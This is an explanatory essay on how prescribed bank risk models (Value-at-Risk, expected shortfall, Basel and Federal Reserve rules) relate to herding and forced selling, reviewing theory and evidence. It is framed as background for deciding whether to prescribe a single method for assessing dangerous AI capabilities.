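# Common risk models in bank regulation, herding, and what they imply for prescribing one way to assess AI capabilities

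## What does it mean for a bank regulator to prescribe a risk model?

A bank funds itself mostly with borrowed money. Depositors and bondholders are owed repayment whatever happens to the bank's loans and securities, while shareholders own what remains, so losses fall on shareholders first. The funding that shareholders provide is the bank's capital. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, warn against the common description of a bank "holding" capital or setting it aside, because capital is a form of funding that can absorb losses. A bank with $100 of assets, $92 of debts and $8 of capital survives a $5 loss and fails after a $10 one. A capital requirement sets the minimum share of a bank's funding that must be capital. Regulators impose it because a failing bank can interrupt services the rest of the economy depends on, such as payments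 and lending.

How much capital a bank needs depends on what it owns. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of supervisors from the Group of Ten industrial countries, agreed on minimum capital of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky assets count for more than safe ones. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, give the American rates for a trading portfolio as zero for government securities and up to 8 percent of book value for corporate debt and shares. Somebody has to measure the risk to set such requirements. A regulator that prescribes a risk model decides how much of that work it does once for all banks and how much each bank does for itself.

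Dangerous-capability assessments test whether an AI model could carry out severely harmful acts or substantially help with them. The people who design these assessments face a similar choice between one prescribed method and many. They look at banking because supervisors there have used both approaches for some thirty years and have had time to find out what goes wrong.

### Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall

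Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that, by the bank's estimate, a portfolio will exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Write f(x) for the probability density of the portfolio's profit or loss x over that period, and p for the small probability. VaR is then the number that satisfies

p = ∫ f(x) dx, integrated from x = −∞ to x = −VaR.

This is the definition in Daníelsson (2003), *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation*, with the sign reversed so that VaR is a positive loss. At 99 percent confidence, p is 1 percent. Banks cannot observe f directly, so they estimate it from past prices, and VaR models differ mainly in how they do this.

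One simple way to calculate VaR is to recalculate the value of today's portfolio under the price changes of each of the past 500 trading days. Suppose the six largest losses are $31 million, $22 million, $18 million, $15 million, $14 million and $12 million. The one-day VaR at 99 percent is $12 million, because the loss was larger on five of the 500 days, or 1 percent.

If the worst loss were $131 million instead of $31 million, VaR would still be $12 million, because it marks only where the bad tail begins. Expected shortfall also accounts for how far the tail extends. The Basel Committee's current standard, *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, defines expected shortfall as the average of all potential losses beyond VaR at a given confidence level. In the example, it rises from $20 million to $40 million.

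### The 1996 market-risk rules

In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk of losses from movements in market prices. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed, subject to conditions set out in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). A bank must compute value at risk (VaR) every day, at 99 percent confidence, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, using at least one year of past data. Its capital charge is the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average daily VaR of the preceding sixty business days.

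Suppose the example bank's VaR has hardly moved for sixty days. The Committee let banks scale a shorter-period VaR up to ten days, usually by multiplying a one-day VaR by the square root of ten, which gives about $38 million here. The capital charge is three times that, or about $114 million. To combine this with the 8 percent rule, the Committee multiplied the charge by 12.5 (the reciprocal of 8 percent), so the trading book adds about $1.4 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets.

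Banks objected to the multiplier more than to anything else in the package. Some argued that multiplying VaR by three discarded the precision of their models. The Committee answered that extreme price movements are more common than the normal distribution implies, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that VaR computed from end-of-day positions leaves out trading within the day. Hendricks and Hirtle added an argument that bears more directly on common models. Even a perfect ten-day VaR at 99 percent is a loss the bank expects to exceed in one ten-day period out of a hundred, or about once in four years. A banking system that used up its market-risk capital that often could be highly unstable, they wrote, particularly if many banks did so at once because they had adopted similar trading strategies.

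The one-year minimum for data was more about uniformity than accuracy. VaR estimates based on shorter histories are less stable, so two banks with the same positions could face quite different capital charges. The Committee concluded from tests that the minimum could significantly reduce these differences. On this point at least, supervisors in 1996 treated disagreement between banks' models as a defect to minimize.

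A bank that builds its own model may be tempted to make it understate risk, so the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) requires the bank to count, each quarter, the days in roughly the last 250 on which its trading loss exceeded its one-day VaR. An accurate model produces two or three of these exceptions a year on average. The multiplier stays at 3 for up to four exceptions. It rises to 3.40 for five and 3.85 for nine, unless the bank can show that its model is sound. For ten or more, it rises to 4, with almost no discretion for the supervisor, and the charge in the example goes from $114 million to $152 million.

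The Committee admitted that the number of exceptions is an imprecise test of a model's accuracy. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8 percent of accurate models and still accept 12.8 percent of models whose VaR covers only 97 percent of days. With normally distributed results, an accurate model's VaR, which covers 99 percent of days, is nearly 25 percent larger than the VaR of those models. The Committee therefore chose a graduated scale instead of a single cut-off.

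The later trading-book rules, whose current version dates from January 2023, replace VaR with expected shortfall as the basis of the capital charge. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the bank computes expected shortfall at 97.5 percent over a base period of ten days, with longer periods, up to 120 days, for risks that take longer to sell or hedge. It must also calibrate the result to the worst twelve months for its current portfolio in a history that goes back at least to 2007. This requirement addresses a weakness the Committee had acknowledged in 1996, that a short history from a long calm period gives a very low measure of risk. Banks still use VaR in backtests. As in 1996, the regulator sets the parameters and leaves the choice of model to the bank. The Committee states, "No particular type of ES model is prescribed."

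### Who chooses, who estimates, who calculates

The 1996 rules are an example of the internal-models approach, under which a bank calculates its own capital requirement with a model that its supervisor has approved. Under a standardised approach, the regulator sets the formula and the risk weights for every bank. In a supervisory stress test, the supervisor estimates, or oversees an estimate of, how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis and how much capital it would have left. The table shows who does what under each approach, using the Federal Reserve's test as the example of a stress test.

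| | Standardised approach | Internal-models approach | Supervisory stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the formula? | The regulator | The bank, with the supervisor's approval | The supervisor |
| Who estimates the parameters? | The regulator sets risk weights; the bank estimates how its positions react to price changes | The bank estimates volatilities and correlations; the regulator sets the confidence level, horizon and minimum data | The supervisor, with the help of data from the banks |
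| Who runs the calculation? | The bank | The bank | The supervisor |

In practice regulators mix these. The current Basel Committee standard requires a bank with an approved internal model to also compute the standardised figure for all its trading desks, partly as a fallback for desks whose models fail and partly to make banks comparable. By contrast, the US regulators' *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 1996) dropped the standardised alternative and required every bank with significant market risk to use its own VaR model. The banks that expected to fall under the rule had said they would use only their own models.

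After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress required the Federal Reserve to run an annual stress test of whether the largest banks have enough capital to absorb losses in bad economic conditions. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario of severe recession, starting from a path for unemployment and fitting other variables to it. It then uses its own models to project each bank's revenues, expenses, losses and capital. For years it kept parts of those models from the banks, but in November 2025 it proposed to publish full documentation annually. The larger banks must also run the scenario through their own models, so in this second exercise they share only the scenario.

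Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used a large US bank's stress-test result to calculate its stress capital buffer, which is part of its capital requirement. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) bases the buffer on the bank's ratio of common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, to risk-weighted assets. The buffer is the fall in that ratio from its starting point to its lowest projected point in the severe scenario, plus four quarters of planned dividends. A bank whose ratio starts at 12.0 percent and falls to 9.2 percent, and which plans dividends worth 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, has a buffer of 3.3 percent.

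The buffer is at least 2.5 percent and is added to a minimum of 4.5 percent for every bank, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Federal Reserve announces final individual capital requirements for large banks* (2024). The bank in the example therefore needs 7.8 percent, before the surcharge for the largest and most complex banks. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the banks in the 2026 test had combined hypothetical losses of more than $708 billion and that their aggregate capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points. The result did not affect the buffers, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to keep them unchanged until 2027, when it can calculate new ones from models that take account of public comments.

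Any of the arrangements in the table can produce uniformity. Under a common formula, two banks with identical positions get the same charge, and neither measures a risk that the formula omits. Banks with different formulas can still share parameters. Daníelsson reported in 2003 that most national supervisors did not let banks use more than one year of data. The one-year minimum was therefore in effect also the maximum, and models of quite different design drew on the same twelve months of prices. Where the supervisor runs the calculation, one mistake in its model can distort the requirement of every bank with the relevant exposure.

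### Four worries that are often run together

Criticism of common risk models often mixes four complaints. Any of them can be true while the others are false, and a remedy for one may not address another.

The complaint about forced selling is that banks react alike. When prices become more volatile, measured risk rises, and banks that sell to stay within their limits push prices down further. This is a case of herding, in which many firms take the same action at the same time, either because they imitate each other or because they must follow the same rule. It can happen even if no bank's model is wrong.

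The danger in a model monoculture, where most firms rely on the same or very similar models, is that they make the same mistakes. Suppose every bank assumed that daily share returns follow a normal distribution. Daníelsson calculated that, on this assumption, a movement of five standard deviations should occur about once in 10,000 years. Daily returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, contain about thirty such movements between 1929 and 2003. Banks that shared the assumption would all have too little capital against such days, even if none of them sold shares in a panic. Using different models would help only partly, because, as the Basel Committee remarked, nearly all models may fail to predict a sudden bout of high volatility. The similarity of banks' models was also in dispute by 2002, when Roger Ferguson, then Vice Chairman of the Federal Reserve's board, replied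 to the critics that the Fed's examiners saw banks measure VaR in highly diverse ways.

Gaming means improving a measured result without reducing the risk it is meant to measure, and a bank can do it alone. The crudest way is to cut positions just before a reporting date and restore them afterwards, which is why the Basel Committee expects banks to meet the requirement continuously, including at the close of each business day. A subtler way exploits the definition of VaR. The bank in the earlier example could sell a kind of insurance that earns a small fee on 499 days and costs $100 million on the worst day. Its VaR would not rise, but its worst loss would grow from $31 million to about $131 million. Using expected shortfall instead prevents this kind of gaming but presumably allows others.

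The last complaint is that regulation can make a bank's own risk management worse. Daníelsson describes a theoretical model he developed with colleagues, in which a bank's board chooses between a fine and a coarse system for monitoring its risk manager. Without regulation, the board prefers the fine system if it is cheap enough. With risk-based regulation, the board may switch to the coarse one. The model shows only that this could happen, and the result isn't based on data. The 1996 rules also contained safeguards against worse risk management. A bank had to use its model's estimates in its daily management and keep a risk-control unit independent of its traders. Supporters of the internal-models approach expected it to improve banks' risk management.

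These worries can push a regulator toward opposite policies. If the regulator replaces internal models with one formula, banks can no longer pick a flattering model, but they also lose whatever protection the differences between models gave against shared error. Letting banks build their own models restores some of that protection, but banks with different models can still all exceed their limits in the same week.

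## How can a shared risk limit make banks sell at the same time?

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital, and its risk model puts VaR at 5 percent of its assets. The bank cannot let VaR exceed its capital, so it can hold at most $200 billion of securities. It holds the full $200 billion, $190 billion of which it bought with borrowed money. The actual rules multiply VaR by three or more, which changes the numbers but not the mechanism.

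Prices then fall by 1 percent. The bank loses $2 billion, leaving it with $198 billion of securities and $8 billion of capital. At a VaR of 5 percent, $8 billion supports only $160 billion of securities, so the bank has to sell $38 billion and repay debt with the proceeds. Falling prices also tend to raise a model's estimate of risk. If the estimate rises to 6 percent, the bank can keep only about $133 billion and has to sell about $65 billion.

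A $2 billion loss leads to such a large sale because of leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its capital. For a bank that is at its limit and whose VaR estimate does not change,

forced sale = assets × fractional fall in price × (leverage − 1).

With leverage of 20, that is 200 × 0.01 × 19, or $38 billion. A bank with the same capital and a VaR of 20 percent could hold only $50 billion of securities, and the same fall in prices would make it sell $2 billion. If its VaR stayed at 5 percent, the bank in the example could instead get back within its limit by raising $1.9 billion from shareholders. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, point out that banks find this difficult to do quickly, especially during a crisis.

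Suppose many banks are in this position and their joint sales push prices down by another 1 percent. A bank whose VaR stayed at 5 percent loses $1.6 billion on its remaining $160 billion. It has $6.4 billion of capital left and must sell another $30 billion. A bank whose VaR rose to 6 percent has fewer assets left, so it loses less and sells about $21 billion in this round. Over the two rounds, the first bank sells $68 billion and the second sells $86 billion, out of an original $200 billion each.

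### Who buys, and does the limit bind?

How far this goes depends on market depth, which is how much the banks can sell before the price moves. The table follows the bank with a constant 5 percent VaR until its sales fall to almost nothing, assuming that all the banks are alike and that prices fall in proportion to the amount they sell.

| Further price fall when each bank sells $38 billion | Total price fall | Securities each bank still holds | Capital left |
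|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1.3% | $150 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 1% | 3.8% | $87 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 2% | 10% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |

Forced selling adds little to the original shock in the deepest of these markets, but in the shallowest it turns a 1 percent fall into a 10 percent fall and nearly wipes the banks out. The difference comes entirely from the buyers. If pension funds or other investors without such a limit have cash and think the price is attractive, the cycle of forced sales and falling prices stops early. A theory of forced selling therefore needs to explain who buys, and a regulator who looks only at banks' models will miss the buyers' effect on the damage.

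The example also assumes that the bank starts at its limit. If it had held $150 billion of securities instead of $200 billion, the first 1 percent fall would have left it with $8.5 billion of capital. That is enough to hold $170 billion of securities at a VaR of 5 percent, so the bank would have sold nothing. Even with VaR at 6 percent, it would have sold only about $7 billion.

Spare capital helps in this way only if the bank is free to use it. Danielsson and colleagues retell a story by the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a traveller arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local rules require a taxi to be at the stand at all times. If supervisors or investors treat a bank's margin above its limit as a new minimum, the bank will sell to protect that margin, just as it would have sold to stay within the original limit.

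### Same holdings, same limit, same estimate

The banks in the example hold the same securities, obey the same kind of limit and use the same estimate of risk. Each of these similarities contributes to the joint sale, but using different models removes only the shared estimate. Suppose one bank's model reacts quickly to the fall in prices and raises its VaR estimate to 6 percent, while another's reacts slowly and stays at 5 percent. The quick bank sells $65 billion and the slow one still sells $38 billion, which is $27 billion less than if it had used the quick bank's model. To avoid selling anything, a bank would need a model whose VaR estimate fell to about 4 percent just after prices had dropped, and models can differ a great deal without any of them doing that.

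Different holdings would reduce simultaneous selling more than different risk models would. A bank that owned none of the falling securities would have lost nothing and had no reason to sell, whatever its model estimated. It could still lose money later, though, because banks short of capital may sell whatever they can, including securities unrelated to the original loss.

A different kind of limit may reduce the selling without preventing it. Danielsson and colleagues remark that a requirement unrelated to measured risk, such as a cap on leverage, does not add to banks' tendency to expand in booms and contract in downturns. In the example, a leverage cap avoids only the extra $27 billion of sales. A bank already at a leverage cap of 20 still sells $38 billion, the same amount as a bank whose VaR never changes. A rule that gave banks several months to get back within their limits would do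 more to prevent the immediate sale, but it would leave weakened banks with large positions for longer.

Much of the early criticism did not separate these causes. The economist Avinash Persaud made the best-known case against what he called market-sensitive risk management in *Sending the Herd Off the Cliff Edge* (2000). He argued that banks with the same data tend to find the same investments attractive and so crowd into them. When some banks hit their daily risk limits and sell, volatility and the correlations between assets rise, which pushes other banks over their limits too. Controls that respond promptly to the market therefore make banks more likely to act together, even though they look prudent in each bank. That October, *The Economist* wrote that "lots of banks have similar investments and similar VAR models" (quoted in Danielsson and Shin, *Endogenous Risk*, 2002). Persaud's argument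 depends much more on the similar investments than on the similar models, since banks that hold the same assets will lose money together whichever risk models they use.

Whitehead (2011), in the law article *Destructive Coordination*, explains that in a mixed group of portfolio managers, different events matter to different people, so when some sell, others hold or buy. Uniform rules make everybody respond in the same way to more events. Market standards can have this effect without any regulator, for instance when firms buy the same compliance software. Whitehead cites a 2010 warning from a committee of central bankers that convergence on a single framework for assessing or managing risk "would encourage herd behaviour and weaken financial stability". But common rules also lower costs and stop banks in one country from undercutting those in another, and he wants regulators to weigh these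 benefits against the risk of simultaneous selling.

### Endogenous risk

Ordinary risk models treat prices as unaffected by anything a bank does. But in the example above, the banks' own sales cause part of the loss. Danielsson and Shin call this endogenous risk, meaning risk from shocks that the system itself generates or amplifies. It arises where people's reactions to their surroundings change those surroundings.

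Danielsson and Shin illustrate this with the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames that wobbled so violently on its opening day in June 2000 that the authorities closed it. Every walker pushes slightly sideways with each step. If a thousand people walk at random, the pushes cancel out, and the chance that they will all fall into step looks negligible. But when the bridge moves, everybody on it adjusts their stance at the same moment, and this makes it move further. In tests after the closure, engineers found that the movement grew only slightly as the number of people on the bridge rose to 156, then grew sharply with ten more. Danielsson and Shin expect something similar in markets, with little or no feedback from trading to prices where a trader is small or where active traders hold diverse positions.

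Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, simulated a whole market with and without a VaR limit on traders. With the limit, prices were lower on average and more volatile, and it was harder to trade without moving the price. These differences were largest in crises. An earlier version, *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, reports that price slumps were also deeper and longer with the limit.

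The same three economists later built a model that they could solve exactly, and their 2013 chapter sets it out. It contains banks and value investors. The banks are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about expected profit, and their one constraint is that VaR may not exceed their capital, V. The interest rate, r, is fixed, and the model leaves out every other channel through which trouble might spread. If the banks become cautious, then, the limit must be the cause. With a single risky asset, they hold an amount

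D = (V/γ) × (μ − r)/σ²,

where μ is the asset's expected return and σ its volatility. The term γ measures how tightly the limit binds. It enters the formula exactly as a dislike of risk would, so an outsider who watched these banks sell might conclude that they had lost their nerve.

The value investors are on the other side. Their demand for the asset is

y = (δ/σ²) × (z − ln P),

where P is the price, δ sets how large this group is, and z is their view of the asset's worth, which random shocks move up and down. They buy more as the price falls. They also buy less at any given discount when volatility is high, so the people who might absorb the banks' sales become less willing to do so just when the sales are heaviest.

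What the banks believe about volatility determines how much they hold, and their holdings determine how strongly prices react to a shock. In equilibrium the volatility that everybody expects is the volatility that occurs. Danielsson and colleagues show that only one relationship between capital and volatility satisfies this condition:

σ(V) = s × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w), with w = α²δ/V.

Here s is the volatility the asset would have without banks, α sets how tight the VaR limit is, and Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function. The ratio w compares the size of the value investors with that of the banks.

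With the chapter's illustrative parameters, s is 40 percent a year and α²δ is 12.5. The formula then gives a volatility of about 13 percent when the banks' capital is 19 units, 30 percent when it is 12 and 59 percent when it is 4. With no capital there are no banks in the market, and volatility returns to 40 percent. When their capital is above about 9 units, the banks have room to absorb shocks, so they make the market calmer than it would be without them. Below that level they amplify shocks, and if their capital falls far enough, a lower price makes them sell.

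When the model has two unrelated risky assets, their prices still become correlated as banks' capital falls, because the same banks hold and sell both. Diversification across assets therefore protects less in a crisis than past correlations suggest. When Danielsson and colleagues applied the same sequence of shocks to the market with and without banks, prices rose much further with banks present and then crashed harder.

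These figures do not measure any real market. The model is calibrated only roughly, to resemble fairly risky shares, and according to the paper almost any other parameters would give curves of the same shape. The 2004 simulations compare a market with a VaR limit to one without it, whereas the later model compares a market with banks under such a limit to a market with no banks at all. The later model therefore cannot show what would happen if a regulator abolished the limit. Risk-neutral banks with no limit would want to borrow and buy without end whenever the expected return exceeded the interest rate, which few people would consider safer.

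Other models give less one-sided results. In a related model, Danielsson and Zigrand find that risk-sensitive regulation can lower systemic risk, although volatility rises, liquidity falls and prices move together more. If too many institutions are exempt, however, such regulation can make systemic risk worse. *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation* (Leippold, Trojani and Vanini, 2006) models investors who differ in their attitudes to risk and anticipate the effect of the limit. It finds that VaR limits may raise or lower the volatility of share prices, and that a limit can lead banks to take on more risk when volatility is high. The theory shows that a common VaR limit can destabilise a market, and that thin capital makes this more likely. Whether it does so on balance depends on assumptions about banks and other market participants that only evidence from actual markets can settle.

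### Leverage, and limits that no regulator imposed

If a bank always takes as much risk as its VaR limit allows, then its leverage is simply

assets / capital = 1 / VaR,

with VaR as a fraction of assets. In the example, a VaR of 5 percent means leverage of 20. If a few calm years bring the estimate down to 4 percent, leverage can rise to 25, and the bank can buy another $50 billion of securities without a dollar of new capital. If many banks do this, their purchases push prices up and keep volatility low, which seems to confirm the lower estimate. The sale after a bad day is the same process in reverse. Danielsson and colleagues conclude that risk models tend to underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in crises.

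Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin are the economists most closely associated with this link between leverage and VaR. In a 2010 model of theirs, which Danielsson and colleagues cite, a VaR limit reduces moral hazard inside a financial firm, the temptation to take risks when somebody else will bear part of the loss. A firm may therefore have good reason to adopt such a limit even when no law requires it, which complicates the case against regulators.

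Danielsson and colleagues favour capital requirements that rise in booms and fall in downturns, so that the rule itself does not force banks to sell in a crisis. But they warn that other pressures to sell would remain. Banks would still use VaR-like formulas to divide capital among their traders, and would make traders cut positions when measured risk rose. Lenders would still ask for more collateral in a downturn. If a regulator stopped prescribing VaR, most banks might still keep a similar limit of their own.

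### Selling because others are about to sell

*Risk management with interdependent choice* (Shin and Morris, 1999) describes how traders can have a reason to sell at the same time even without a formal limit. It compares ordinary risk management to roulette, where the players' bets have no effect on the wheel. A trader whose profits depend on what other traders do is playing something more like poker. If others are about to sell, the price will fall, so a trader who cares about next week's price has a reason to sell first.

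In their illustration, the next price of an asset is θ − λs, where θ is the asset's underlying worth, s is the proportion of traders who sell, and λ measures how strongly the price responds to sales. Each trader has a slightly different estimate of θ. Shin and Morris show that these small differences largely rule out multiple outcomes. Without them, a belief that everybody will sell and a belief that nobody will could both prove correct. With them, each trader has to think about what the others have seen, and the best course is a switching strategy, in which all traders use the same threshold and sell if their estimate of θ is below it or hold if it is above.

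Suppose λ is 10, the threshold is 95, and the estimates are accurate. If θ is 96, almost nobody sells and the price is about 96. If θ is 94, almost everybody sells and the price is about 84. Prices in between hardly ever occur. Shin and Morris also conclude that a moderate fall is very unlikely in such a market.

As long as θ stays well above the threshold, prices behave as an ordinary risk model would predict, so a bank could pass its backtests for years with a model that ignores other traders. The data that would expose the error arrive only when θ approaches the threshold, which is too late for them to be useful.

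Differences between traders' estimates of θ do help when they are wide, because some estimates are then above the threshold and others below it, and the sales are less concentrated. If the estimates become more precise, traders agree more closely and the break becomes sharper. Shin and Morris use this to question the calls for greater transparency that followed the crises of 1997 and 1998. Better information can make a sudden price movement more violent, but it can also shift the threshold so that such movements occur in different circumstances, and the overall effect may be good or bad. They do see one clear benefit in transparency, since it can teach traders who ignore each other's positions to take them into account.

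Even traders who understood all this would have a reason to take positions that are too large, because a trader who copies a popular position makes the eventual rush to sell worse for the others without bearing the losses this causes them. Shin and Morris think the Basel Committee's multiplier of three may offset some of this harm, but they doubt that regulators could ever remove most of it.

These effects are strongest where traders have short horizons, heavy debts and similar positions. An investor who has borrowed nothing and can wait ten years may see the fall from 94 to 84 as a chance to buy. With enough such investors, λ would be small and traders would have little reason to sell before others do.

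### When the safest choice for each bank is not the safest for all

In 2001, seven academics, including Danielsson, Goodhart and Shin, objected to the plans for Basel II, the Basel Committee's next set of capital rules. Part of their objection, as Danielsson and colleagues later summarised it, was that the rules rested on a fallacy of composition, the belief that the banking system must be safe if every bank is safe. Forced selling is one counterexample, because a sale that protects one bank lowers the price for the others. Diversification is another, even when no bank sells anything.

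In a simple example, two banks can invest in two assets whose risks are independent. In any year, each asset has a 10 percent chance of losing a tenth of its value and a 1 percent chance of losing a fifth. A bank fails if it loses more than 8 percent of its assets. If each bank puts everything into a different asset, each has an 11 percent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 11 percent of 11 percent, or about 1.2 percent. If each bank instead divides its money equally between the two assets, it fails only if both assets fall or either one loses a fifth. This lowers each bank's chance of failing from 11 percent to about 3 percent. But because the banks now own the same assets, they always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from about 1.2 percent to about 3 percent.

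Wagner (2010) argues more generally in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* that diversification lowers each institution's own chance of failure but makes institutions more alike, so a crisis that hits all of them at once becomes more likely. In *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale and colleagues (2011) examine model systems with many banks and assets. They suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another, which would keep some of the protection without making every portfolio the same.

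Whether the trade-off is worth making depends on how much worse it is for banks to fail together than separately. In the two-bank example, exactly one bank fails in nearly 20 percent of years if their portfolios are separate, and never if they are identical. If the aim is to minimise the expected cost of failures, separate portfolios are better only if a joint failure costs more than about eleven times as much as a single one. That could well be true of large banks, because when only one fails, the other can take over its customers. If the banks are small and their failures don't affect anyone else, a regulator would do better to let them all diversify in the same way.

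## Have banks been seen selling because their risk models told them to?

When many banks sell at once, market prices do not show why. The banks may have reached their risk limits, lost money on the same securities, or had lenders stop renewing their loans. Data on individual banks can sometimes separate these causes. A VaR limit restricts net risk, so a trading desk close to its limit should sell more than a desk well below it, and should sell volatile securities first. A bank that has lost its funding sells whatever it can turn into cash, which often means its safest securities. If the cause is losses on shared holdings, banks lose money on the same days even when none of them is near a limit.

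Sales within days of a shock are more likely to result from limits that a bank sets itself than from the regulatory capital charge, unless the bank sells because it expects the charge to rise. A bank's own limit for a trading desk applies to the full VaR every day. The capital charge under the 1996 rules reacts slowly, because it usually depends on a sixty-day average of VaR. If the VaR of the bank in the earlier example doubled overnight and stayed there, its charge would rise from $114 million to about $116 million after one day and $152 million after twenty.

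### Autumn 1998

In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying part of its debt. The following month, fourteen banks and securities firms put $3.6 billion into Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with very large debts, to keep it from collapsing. Persaud and other critics used this period as evidence against VaR. But LTCM was not a bank, and no bank regulator set its capital. It had lost most of its own money, and a fund in that position has to cut its holdings whether or not it calculates VaR. Bank regulation could have made matters worse only if banks' own risk limits made them sell too.

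*Estimating Bank Trading Risk* (O'Brien and Berkowitz, 2007) examines confidential daily trading revenues from six large American banks, covering about 1,200 days for each bank from January 1998. All six had runs of losses in the late summer and autumn of 1998. One bank had a daily result more than ten standard deviations below its average. Even so, average daily revenue in the second half of 1998 stayed positive at every bank, at 0.15 to 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 to 1.05 over the full samples. These revenues include fees and interest, which can hide losses on the banks' positions.

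Losing money in the same weeks does not prove that the banks held the same things. O'Brien and Berkowitz could not see the banks' positions, so they inferred them from the way revenue moved with the markets. Their model is

w = V₁r₁ + V₂r₂ + … + V_K r_K,

where w is the day's change in the value of a bank's portfolio, r₁ to r_K are the day's proportional price changes in K markets, and V₁ to V_K are the bank's positions in them. A positive V means that the bank gains when that market rises. The estimated positions in shares, currencies and credit were small on average and differed in sign from bank to bank. Interest rates were the exception. Five of the six banks tended to lose when rates rose, and their exposure was larger when rates were low.

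The banks' daily revenues were positively but weakly correlated. Correlations for the fifteen pairs of banks ranged from 0.03 to 0.42 and averaged about 0.15. Correlations between their VaR figures had no common pattern, and nine of the fifteen were negative. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) had reported a similar lack of pattern for the same six banks over a shorter period. It also reported that the banks' VaR models forecast risk poorly.

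This is evidence that American banks were not all making the same trades, but it is weaker evidence against forced selling. If a bank's VaR rises above its limit, the bank sells until VaR is back at the limit, so the reported figure may hardly change while the bank's holdings shrink. The main statistical model also assumes that positions do not depend on market movements, which is untrue in a forced sale. O'Brien and Berkowitz therefore re-estimated the positions over rolling periods of 150 days and again found no common movement outside interest rates. But estimates over periods that long can easily miss a sale that lasts two or three weeks.

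In *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (2006), Philippe Jorion tested the herding claim with quarterly figures for trading revenue and for capital charges based on VaR. He found a fair amount of diversification, both between banks and between the business lines within each bank, and concluded that the low correlations do not support the concern about systemic risk. He also found no evidence that trading revenues became more volatile after 1998. Quarterly data, however, are even less suited than daily data to detecting a brief sale. Jorion's theoretical point that herding through VaR requires institutions to have positions in common is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on the data.

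### Japanese government bonds in 2003

Traders call the 2003 jump in Japanese government bond yields the "VaR shock". The ten-year yield rose from 0.5 percent in June to 1.6 percent in September, according to Macrosynergy's *Quantitative easing and "VaR shocks"*. A rise of this size cuts the price of a ten-year bond by about a tenth. The standard deviation of daily changes in the yield, measured over sixty days, rose from 0.02 to more than 0.07 percentage points.

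The second change matters more for a VaR limit. If volatility rises to three and a half times its earlier level, so does the VaR of an unchanged bond holding. A bank that had been using a quarter of its limit would still be within it. One that had been using half would need to sell more than 40 percent of its bonds, and one at its limit would need to sell about 70 percent.

Japanese banks, securities dealers and foreign investors sold. The sell-off ended when yields had risen far enough to attract the postal savings system, pension funds and insurers, which did not manage their holdings by VaR. This closely fits the theory, including its claim that investors without a limit stop the cycle. The newspaper Business Recorder reported that analysts at J.P. Morgan also blamed VaR, specifically the internal limits of local banks and foreign investors.

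These accounts don't compare similar banks. The sellers differed from the buyers in many ways besides their use of VaR. When yields triple, a pension fund with obligations decades away has good reason to buy, while a bank that funds long-term bonds with short-term deposits has good reason to sell. Banks that had crowded into bonds yielding 0.5 percent might also have sold quickly once they saw others selling, even without a VaR limit. To settle the question, we would need to know whether banks near their limits sold more than banks that held the same bonds but were further from their limits.

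### Forced selling outside bank regulation

Two stock market episodes are useful comparisons because bank capital rules played no direct part in them. In the crash of October 1987, many investors were using portfolio insurance, computer programs that sold shares automatically when prices fell to preset levels. According to Whitehead, these sales lowered prices, which triggered further sales by other programs. The programs placed the orders themselves, so the link between the rule and the sale is clearer than in any of the banking episodes.

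In August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares by statistical methods suddenly lost money, while the stock market as a whole moved much less. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which buys shares that have recently done badly and sells short those that have done well. The simulated strategy lost nearly 7 percent from 7 to 9 August and regained most of this on 10 August.

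Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its trades moved prices against every other fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then cut their own positions. The rapid recovery supports this explanation, since news about the companies would have affected prices for longer. The explanation requires shared holdings, borrowed money and one hurried seller, but not a shared risk model, let alone one that a regulator had prescribed. Statistical funds often used similar methods to choose shares, so a kind of model monoculture may have produced the shared holdings, but these models were for picking investments, not measuring risk.

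### The crisis of 2007 to 2009

Large dealers and investment banks sharply reduced their debts and assets during the financial crisis, according to evidence from Adrian and Shin cited by Danielsson and colleagues. *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market* (Li, Petrasek and Tian, 2025) reports that a later Adrian and Shin paper found that banks kept the ratio of VaR to capital roughly constant. We would expect this if VaR limits governed leverage.

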